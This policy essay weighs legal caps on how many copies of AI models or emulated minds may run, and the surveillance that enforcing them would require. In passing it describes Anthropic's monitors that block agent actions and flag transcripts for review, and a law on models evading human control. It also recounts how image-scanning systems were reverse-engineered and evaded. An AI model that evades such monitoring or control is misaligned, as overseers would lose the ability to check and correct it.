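Both counts came from a company's own records. A cooperative laboratory evidently can count its agents, and Anthropic also checks what they do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. If all the decisions came from the 30,000 agents on the main platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average. Such a company would need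 little new technology to obey a cap on copies, as long as it wanted to. Checking the count from outside would take the same inspectors, meters and seals as at an emulation site.

### Limits on computing power for inference

Most existing rules concern training. As Ansari explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The same number of operations would run about 45,000 streams of the 70-billion-parameter model for a year. The threshold doesn't count operations spent running a model, and it doesn't limit how many copies a developer may run after crossing it.

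In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to measuring the capacity to run models. It required companies to report clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough for 4.3 million streams of the same model. A company could have run two million copies on a cluster half that size without reporting it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

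Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for tamper-proof chips that stop after a set number of operations, a form of the chip-level metering described earlier. Such a limit would cap the total text a chip could produce, whichever model it ran, but not how many streams produced it. A government could also cap the total operations for a whole company. It would have to decide whether to count training and inference together, because a company with one allowance for both might respond to a limit on copies by training more models, or to a limit on training by running more copies.

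Baker and colleagues studied how states could verify rules about the mass deployment of AI. They set their threshold at thousands of chips so that inspectors needn't intrude on smaller activities. But a thousand H100s can run about 43,000 streams by the formula. A cap meant to stop a company from deploying a workforce of 10,000 agents would need a far lower threshold for inspection.

Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, because the monitors have to know about all the inference that takes place. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Customers don't need the weights, only the model's answers. This approach stops working if somebody steals the weights, and it cannot work for a model whose developer has published them.

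### Cloud quotas and customer identification

Cloud companies already limit how many accelerators a new customer can rent, and companies that sell access to models limit how much text a customer can request per minute. They do this to ration scarce equipment and reduce fraud. A government could turn these limits into legal quotas. The proposal closest to this in Ansari's review comes from Egan and Heim, who want providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

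A customer can get around a quota by dividing the copies among several providers, and loses almost nothing by doing so if the copies do separate jobs. If each of five providers allows 100 accelerators per customer, one customer can have 500 and run about 21,000 streams. The quota therefore has to apply to the customer's total across providers, so the providers must identify each customer and report to a common authority.

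Banks already follow rules of this kind, called know-your-customer rules. In cloud computing, they would require a provider to establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns the company, who its key staff are and what it wants the computing for. Executive Order 14110 included identity checks on foreign customers of American providers. Ansari regards this as a precedent and thinks the general idea is achievable in the near term, though coordination between providers is the main difficulty. He also cites RAND's analysis that such checks don't have to depend on a threshold of computing power. This matters for copies of small models, which may never use enough to reach one.

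Identifying customers lets the authority learn who is renting hardware, but not how many copies each customer runs. Companies that resell access make the copies harder to count, because the cloud provider sees a reseller as one customer even when it serves thousands of users. On-premises machines do not appear in any cloud company's records, so a separate rule would have to require their owners to report.

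### Identifiers for agents

An agent that carried an identity number could be counted wherever it did business, no matter who owned its chips. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human who can answer for it, and other scholars, such as Chan and colleagues in *IDs for AI Systems*, have proposed ways to do this. Thick identification separates one agent from another, which Arbel and colleagues consider much harder.

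Their own proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and sign contracts, but only by presenting a unique digital certificate. Since agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, the AI systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with copies they trusted. Badly run corporations would lose their assets and disappear. They expect this to produce stable organisations that respond to fines and lawsuits as ordinary firms do.

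This would make a cap per owner easier to apply, because every corporation would have a known human owner whose holdings could be added up. It would not by itself reveal the number of copies, because the certificate identifies the corporation, which could have one agent or 10,000 working behind it. Arbel and colleagues rely on liability instead of a limit on numbers, so a corporation could have more copies if it was prepared to pay for the damage they caused.

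Identifiers also work only if others refuse to deal with agents that lack them. Banks and marketplaces could be required to refuse, as they could with unlicensed emulated lawyers, but an agent that only writes code for its owner doesn't need to deal with either. Two copies can also share an identifier if it is just a number in a file. Anonymous tokens and trusted chips are meant to solve this problem for emulated minds.

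The law has barely begun to address this. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that a model will evade human control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute such an evasion when the system consists of millions of instances, some of which have started others.

### The laboratory's own copies and the calls to slow down

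AI companies' internal copies have attracted attention because they help build the next model. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which presents evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's three scenarios, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If one agent did the work of one person, reaching the lower figure would take 9,900 agents. By the formula, they would need about 230 H100s, or about 4,200 if they had long histories. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic wants the world to have a way to pause AI development.

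In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary describes the responses in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured independent evaluators and advisers. Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's. Ghaffary reports no proposal to limit how many copies of a model may run, but the evaluators could help enforce such a limit, since someone with an employee's access can see how many agents are running.

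METR's review of Anthropic, published in November, suggests why some people might want such a limit. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say by how much. He noted that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic had redacted much of the report and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

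Halving the number of agents would probably not halve that pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a company with fewer agents could run them faster or give them to its best staff. A cap might exempt safety research, but somebody would have to decide which work qualified. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and about 12% of its computing for research led by AI. Those figures count work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally. An exemption would give the company an incentive to count that work as safety research instead.

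### Reasons for a cap and what it would cost

One argument for a cap is that human reviewers cannot keep up with the copies. Besides the monitor that blocks actions, Anthropic has a second system that reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, and about 50 of those reach a human. If the number of agents grew tenfold and the number of reviewers stayed the same, people would see a smaller share of the odd cases. A cap tied to review capacity would slow that decline and give a company a reason to hire reviewers. A cap could also reduce the damage from a fault that all the copies share, because they would repeat it fewer times before somebody noticed.

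The argument about wages that began with Hanson's emulations also applies to AI models. A model costs much less to copy than an emulation and works without a minimum wage, so it could push pay below the lowest wage an emulated lawyer would set. But a cap on copies of each model would protect pay no better than a cap on copies of each mind, because several companies sell similar models. To protect wages, the limit would have to cover all models together, which would make it a limit on computing for inference.

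A cap would affect ordinary users. Suppose a country allows a million streams at once and each user chats for ten minutes a day. If use were spread evenly over the day, the streams would serve 144 million people. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents, running around the clock, would use as much of the cap as 4.3 million of those people. If providers sold streams to the highest bidder, companies with agents would tend to outbid students and small firms. A regulator could reserve some streams for chats, but a company could then run its agents through chat accounts.

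The shortage may exist even without a law. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. As long as chips are that scarce, a cap has no effect unless it is strict, in which case it raises prices further. According to an article on the same list, the leading laboratories do not yet use most AI computing. A limit on what they run internally would therefore not affect most of the world's chips.

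Open models, whose weights are published, weaken a cap more than anything else. Epoch AI found in May that they were about four months behind the best closed models. A customer who had used up her quota of the newest closed model could switch to an open one a few months behind it and run it on any chips she could find. Providers could not count those copies, so only control over the hardware would limit them. A government could forbid developers to publish new weights, but people could still run the models they had already downloaded.

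Hardware control also fails when the model is small enough. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Such models are less capable than the best ones, but they have kept improving. A cap on AI copies would therefore work fairly well for the newest and largest models, which only a few companies can run, but hardly at all for models that have been out for a year or two. I think the cap would still be of some use to a government worried about research inside laboratories. It looks like a poor bargain for a government worried about wages, which would pay the full cost in more expensive services while much of the routine work moved to open models.

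### How emulations differ

The largest technical difference between AI models and emulations is that AI streams can share memory. Forty-three AI streams can use one set of weights because none of them changes it, but each running emulation needs its own memory because its synapses change. Eighteen H100s could hold at most one copy of the $60-a-day lawyer, but they could do the arithmetic for about 770 AI streams. A limit on hardware is therefore much tighter for emulations, and an accounting error of a few hundred chips would allow fewer extra emulations than extra AI streams.

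The owner also cannot switch to a smaller version of an emulated mind as easily as to a smaller AI model. A different model a tenth the size is an acceptable replacement if it answers customers' questions well enough. An emulator might become ten times more efficient, but if the host achieved this by discarding a person's memories, it would no longer be running the same person. The equivalent of an open-weight model would be a mind file that its owner had published or a thief had leaked. Few people would publish theirs, though a few would be enough for the wage argument to hold.

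An AI agent waiting for a reply takes up memory for its history but needs almost no computing power, so a provider can keep many more agents than it could run at once. An emulation, by contrast, uses computing power whenever she is awake, even if she has nothing to do. Her host would have to pause her to save that computing power.

Enforcing a cap on emulations would differ from enforcing one on AI models. When an AI service reaches its limit, the next request waits in a queue or fails, and the user tries again later. If a legislature lowered the cap on emulations from 1,000 to 900, somebody would have to choose 100 emulated people to pause, with no date set for restarting them.

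## Surveillance and control over the hardware minds live on

An agency that can pause 100 emulated people to meet a lower cap has a power that no police force has over people with bodies. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that society have this kind of power over any hardware that could house a mind, including private computers, because they expect much of moral and practical importance to happen there. This would extend monitoring beyond licensed data centres, potentially to laptops in people's homes.

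Bostrom and Shulman's main reason for controlling hardware is that someone could create a mind, imprison it, mistreat it and kill it, all within one computer, without anyone outside seeing. They suggest an equivalent of child protection services for such minds. Piracy, which they compare to kidnapping, is just as hidden when the thief runs the stolen mind at home. A rule against mass-producing voters, which they think a democracy may need, would also be hard to enforce if anybody could break it undetected on a private machine.

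These purposes require different depths of inspection. To cap the number of copies, an inspector only has to know that a machine isn't running more minds than its licence allows. To catch a kidnapper, the inspector has to know whose mind the machine is running. To find torture, the inspector has to know what that mind is experiencing, which the private counting methods described earlier are designed not to reveal.

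### From a few thousand sites to every home

The number of places to monitor depends on how much hardware a mind needs. Each figure in the table is Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips divided by the number of chips per mind. These figures are upper limits because most of those chips are in sites much larger than the minimum needed to run one mind.

| Hardware one mind needs | Most sites that could each hold one | Where inspectors would have to look |
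|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | About 2,000 | Large data centres |
| 625 chips | About 32,000 | Smaller data centres, universities |
| 18 chips | About 1.1 million | Server rooms and offices |
| One home computer | Hundreds of millions | Homes |

Monitoring the hardware at the top of the table affects companies that already deal with auditors and safety inspectors, while monitoring the hardware at the bottom affects nearly everyone, almost none of whom are holding a captive mind. If 1,000 of 500 million home computers each held a captive mind, inspectors would have to search half a million computers, on average, to find one.

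### Reading a mind and searching a house

Police who search a lawyer's house may read her diary, but they cannot read her memory, and she can refuse to answer questions. An emulated lawyer's memories are in her mind file. Nobody can yet translate a map of synapses into memories, and this may remain difficult long after emulation works, but an inspector who has the file doesn't need to. He can start a copy, question her, and go back to the saved state to try a different approach until one of the copies talks, without the lawyer ever finding out. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could also reveal a person's psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could exploit in every copy.

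Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a hypothetical case of complete access. A non-profit company builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and wants to be sure that she is safe. It secretly puts her in virtual situations, including fake escapes in which she seems able to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also regularly erases her memory when she behaves well, in case she has begun to form a plan. The company's motive is public safety, as an inspector's would be, but Bradley and Saad argue that doing this to a human would be grossly wrong.

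The high cost of surveillance has also protected people's privacy. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, point out that democracies restrain their police partly by making searches expensive. The average American wiretap in 2020 cost $119,000. If the hardware for one copy of the contract lawyer costs $30 a day, an agency could question nearly 4,000 copies of her for a day each with the same money.

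A law could treat starting a copy to question it as an interrogation, and give the copy the same rights to silence and a lawyer as anyone else. The cap on copies could help enforce this if it also applied to the police, because they would need a licensed chip to run the copy.

### Scanning that spreads to new targets

The closest dispute about inspecting private machines concerns client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone or computer checks her files. In the usual design, a child protection organisation compiles fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse, and the phone's maker installs the list on every phone. The scanner calculates a fingerprint for each picture, using a method that still works if the picture is resized or slightly changed, and reports any matches. Encrypting messages doesn't prevent this, because the phone checks the picture before encrypting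 it.

Abelson and colleagues object that only policy, not technology, confines the scanner to its original purpose. One small update could add photographs of dissident religious leaders to the list. They cite Green Dam, a program that China ordered for every new PC from 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. It was so badly written that any website its user visited could take control of the PC.

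The European Union's long debate over a law nicknamed Chat Control shows pressure both to expand and to limit the scanning of private messages. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages for child abuse. In July 2026 the EU revived a temporary rule that lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the new version rules out client-side scanning, which the previous one had allowed. Little more than four months later, a leaked proposal for the permanent law would have dropped the express protection for encrypted messages. According to the German article *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning again.

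Negotiators also disagreed about what companies may look for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine member states wanted to include previously unknown images and attempts to groom children, as well as images already on a list. More than 600 scientists replied in an open letter that nobody can currently detect new images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they compared scanning messages before encryption to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, has dismissed such technical worries as misconceptions and argues that, given the scale of the abuse, it would be a mistake to limit detection to individual suspects.

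A scanner for hidden emulations would resemble the disputed detectors for unknown material, because a kidnapper's emulator would not be on any list. If it checked 500 million computers with an error rate of 1%, it would put five million innocent households under suspicion. Kidnappers could also study the scanner on their own computers to learn how to evade it. When Apple announced a scanning plan in August 2021, its phone software already contained an early version of the fingerprinting program, which outsiders reverse-engineered in about two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had made harmless pictures that matched the fingerprints of other images. In a different study that Abelson and colleagues cite, researchers got 99.9% of images past a scanner by making almost imperceptible changes to them.

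Bostrom and Shulman list reasons for regulating what happens inside computers, ranging from preventing murder to enforcing minimum wages and gambling and drug laws. They seem to be predicting this more than proposing it, since they suppose that most people will live in computers by then and that the law will follow them. But officials who could check a private computer for torture could also check it for gambling. A chip registry gives them much less to misuse, because it does not record what the chips are computing. The worry that surveillance will spread to other uses therefore applies mainly to monitoring for abuse, and only weakly to a cap on the total number of copies.

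### Access for the government, and for anyone else who finds it

Governments have tried before to build their own access into hardware. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold half of it. With every call, the chip sent a block of data identifying the key investigators needed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A random fake would pass about once in 65,536 attempts, so a user who kept trying could use the strong encryption without giving the government access. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

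The flaw in Clipper helped users escape surveillance, but a flaw in a system for stopping chips could help attackers. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, points out that the company's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes Nvidia's warning that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's statement also used Clipper as a cautionary example, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because China's regulator had just summoned it over alleged backdoors, but the danger to hospitals exists whatever the company's motives.

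The owner knows when she buys the chip that its licence expires, so the licence is not a secret backdoor. This avoids some of Nvidia's objection, but a thief who obtained the signing keys could still withhold or forge licences.

Even without a kill switch, a government can stop a machine by withholding something it needs. The American F-35 fighter jets flown by US allies have no kill switch, despite rumours that Kellerman discusses in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, but they depend on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the United States could cut off. Emulators would need updates too. Abelson and colleagues describe how French and Dutch police intercepted messages on Encrochat, a chat app used by drug dealers, by taking over its update server and sending out a doctored version of the app. Anyone who took over an emulator's update server could alter the emulated minds.

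Bostrom and Shulman explain why this would tempt states as well as criminals. An invader who massacres a human population destroys most of the country's production, but an attacker who replaced an emulated population with loyal minds and left the computers intact would take over that production.

### Control over who runs, and how fast

The agency that issues licences could abuse its position without exploiting any flaw. If it slowed the opposition's emulated supporters to a tenth of normal speed for the 30 days before an election, supposedly for safety checks, they would experience only three days of the campaign. It could also pause a critic before the vote and restart her afterwards. Unlike a prisoner, who can write to a lawyer or go on hunger strike, she couldn't do anything while paused, and she might not notice the gap until she checked the date.

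The threat of a pause might be enough to keep emulated people quiet, and it could work across borders. Kellerman argues that letting the United States track AI chips and disable them remotely would give one country enormous power. If the chips ran emulated people, the United States could pause another country's citizens. Other countries would find it hard to avoid this by making their own chips. The EU has committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing to 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that its share will reach only 11.7%.

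Copied enforcers would make such a government harder to remove. Dictators normally depend on large numbers of soldiers and officials, who grow old, have doubts and sometimes refuse orders. The emulated police that Shulman imagined, all recent copies of one loyal mind, would do none of these things. He thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom and Shulman similarly expect that exact copies of committed minds could indefinitely enforce minority rights, tyranny or the renunciation of war.

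These writers also see danger in having no control. Bostrom and Shulman argue that unregulated evolution among digital minds would favour whatever reproduces fastest over the values of today's governments and voters. Shulman feared that this could end with a population that earlier generations would consider completely worthless.

That is an argument for some kind of limit, but it doesn't require copied police. Such police would need an exemption from the copy cap, and that exemption is one of the most dangerous clauses a legislature could add. If chips, records and human inspectors can enforce the limit well enough, the exemption is unnecessary.

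### Dividing the power to license and inspect

The simplest protection is to divide the signing keys among several institutions. If a licence needs signatures from all five of them, any one institution can halt everybody by refusing. If one signature is enough, a single corrupt institution can license a secret farm. In general, when *n* institutions hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures:

institutions needed to license a secret farm = *k*

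institutions needed to halt everybody = *n* − *k* + 1

If five institutions hold keys and three must sign, at least three of them have to take part in either abuse. This works only if the institutions are independent. If all five are ministries that answer to the same president, the president can order three of them to sign.

Apple tried to divide control in the scanning system it proposed in 2021. An image would go on the list to scan for only if child protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn nothing about a user's pictures until the user's phone had found 30 matches, which an employee would then review. Abelson and colleagues respected the engineering but judged the design untrustworthy. They argued that a government could press Apple to drop the two-jurisdiction rule, or that two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit a list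 together.

Publishing the inspection software would let outsiders check what it looks for, though they might miss something. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about Robert Morris, chief scientist at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre, who was certain that the agency could find any backdoor in a program of under 10,000 lines. His elite team then failed to find the traps that James Gosler, of Sandia National Laboratories, had hidden in a program of under 3,000 lines. A program that only counts copies could be short, but one that judges whether a mind is suffering would probably be enormous.

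A law could also limit who is inspected and what inspectors may report. The European Parliament wants scanning for child abuse to target specific users, with approval in advance, and to cover only known images. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that under the Commission's original plan for compulsory scanning, each order would have lasted at most 24 months, or 12 for grooming, and required the least intrusive technology available. Companies and users could have appealed. An emulation law could adopt similar terms and allow inspectors to report only whether a site had exceeded its licence.

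Targeted searches work less well against hidden abuse, because a judge needs grounds for suspicion and a captive emulation has no teacher or neighbour to provide them. An untested and partial remedy would be to give every approved emulator a private line to a protection agency, so that a mistreated emulation could ask for help without anyone reading her mind. This would mainly protect emulations from legal but abusive employers, since a kidnapper would use an unapproved emulator.

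An emulation also needs a chance to appeal before the agency pauses her, because she cannot argue her case while paused. The agency could let her keep running until a court decides, perhaps with limits on her work. If she is dangerous enough to need pausing immediately, a lawyer or another copy of her could represent her, but even if she won, she would have missed months of her friends' lives.

These safeguards seem practical for a few thousand licensed sites, where judges and inspectors could consider each case, but they could not do that for hundreds of millions of homes. If a mind fits on a home computer, a government will have to choose between scanning everyone's computers automatically and accepting that some abuse will go unseen. Experience with client-side scanning suggests that automatic scanning would miss much of the abuse too.

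### What happens to an illegal copy

Suppose inspectors discover a 501st copy of the contract lawyer, six months after an employer started her without permission. She has done nothing wrong. She has made friends and learned a new area of law, and her original may not know that she exists.

Deleting her would bring the number back to 500 immediately, but it might be murder. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Those who believe the person survives might see deleting an hour-old copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. The 501st copy, however, would lose six months that nobody else remembers. Bradley and Saad include wrongful destruction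 among the wrongs an emulation could suffer.

Deleting illegal copies would also make the cap harder to enforce. If the copies expected to be deleted when inspectors found them, they would help their makers hide them. A maker might also delete a copy to destroy the evidence, so the law should punish this more severely than making the copy.

Pausing her is reversible, and a stored file doesn't take up a place under any of the caps. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that society could preserve the saved states of early AI systems to benefit those systems later. But a pause with no end date may become permanent if nobody pays for hardware to restart her. A law could reduce that risk by giving her the next free place.

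China's one-child policy, which ended in 2015, is a precedent for penalising people whose existence broke the rules. Parents who had an unauthorised child owed a large fine, and many local officials refused to register the child until they paid. An unregistered child could not normally attend a state school, get an identity card or, as an adult, marry legally. China's 2010 census counted about 13 million unregistered people, roughly 1% of the population. Some lacked papers for other reasons, but many were unauthorised births. In January 2016 the central government told local officials to register everybody without conditions. Withholding registration had punished children for their parents' decisions and made the state's population records less accurate. A copy cap depends on accurate records, so refusing to register unauthorised copies would undermine it.

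Giving illegal copies legal status avoids this, but it could reward people who make copies to win elections. Suppose 1,000 voters split 520 to 480, and a supporter of the losing side makes 100 illegal copies of herself. Her side wins 580 to 520 if each copy has a vote, but still loses if she and her copies share one vote. Bostrom and Shulman hold that how a mind came into existence does not affect its moral status, but they would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them.

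Reduced voting power is much milder than deletion, but a copy who had lived apart from her original for ten years, and disagreed with her about everything, would still have only about a hundredth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn against letting digital minds become an abused subordinate caste. A reasonable compromise would be to give illegal copies full protection from harm and the right to work, and to restrict only their votes. To keep the total under the cap, the agency could withhold new licences until enough places became free.

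The main penalty should then fall on the maker, but a fine would have to be very large. A hidden copy who earns $350 a day and uses $30 of electricity brings in about $117,000 a year, before the cost of her chips. If inspectors find only 1% of hidden copies each year, the fine must exceed $11.7 million per copy for the expected penalty to outweigh that income. Few employers could pay this for a whole workforce, so the law would probably need prison sentences too. Prison may not deter emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared cause. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions might have to target such a group's goals, or whoever created its members.

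Guilt is harder to assign when the lawyer copied herself. The new copy remembers deciding to break the law, because she and her original were the same person at the time. Bostrom and Shulman note that courts already hold people responsible for what they did years earlier, and think related copies might share responsibility in a similar way. On that view, the willing lawyer's copy would be an accomplice, while a copy started from a stolen file would be only a victim.

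Courts often confiscate the equipment used in a crime. When the victim is an emulated mind running on that equipment, seizing the chips and switching them off would pause her, so the court would have to appoint someone to keep them running and pay for the electricity.
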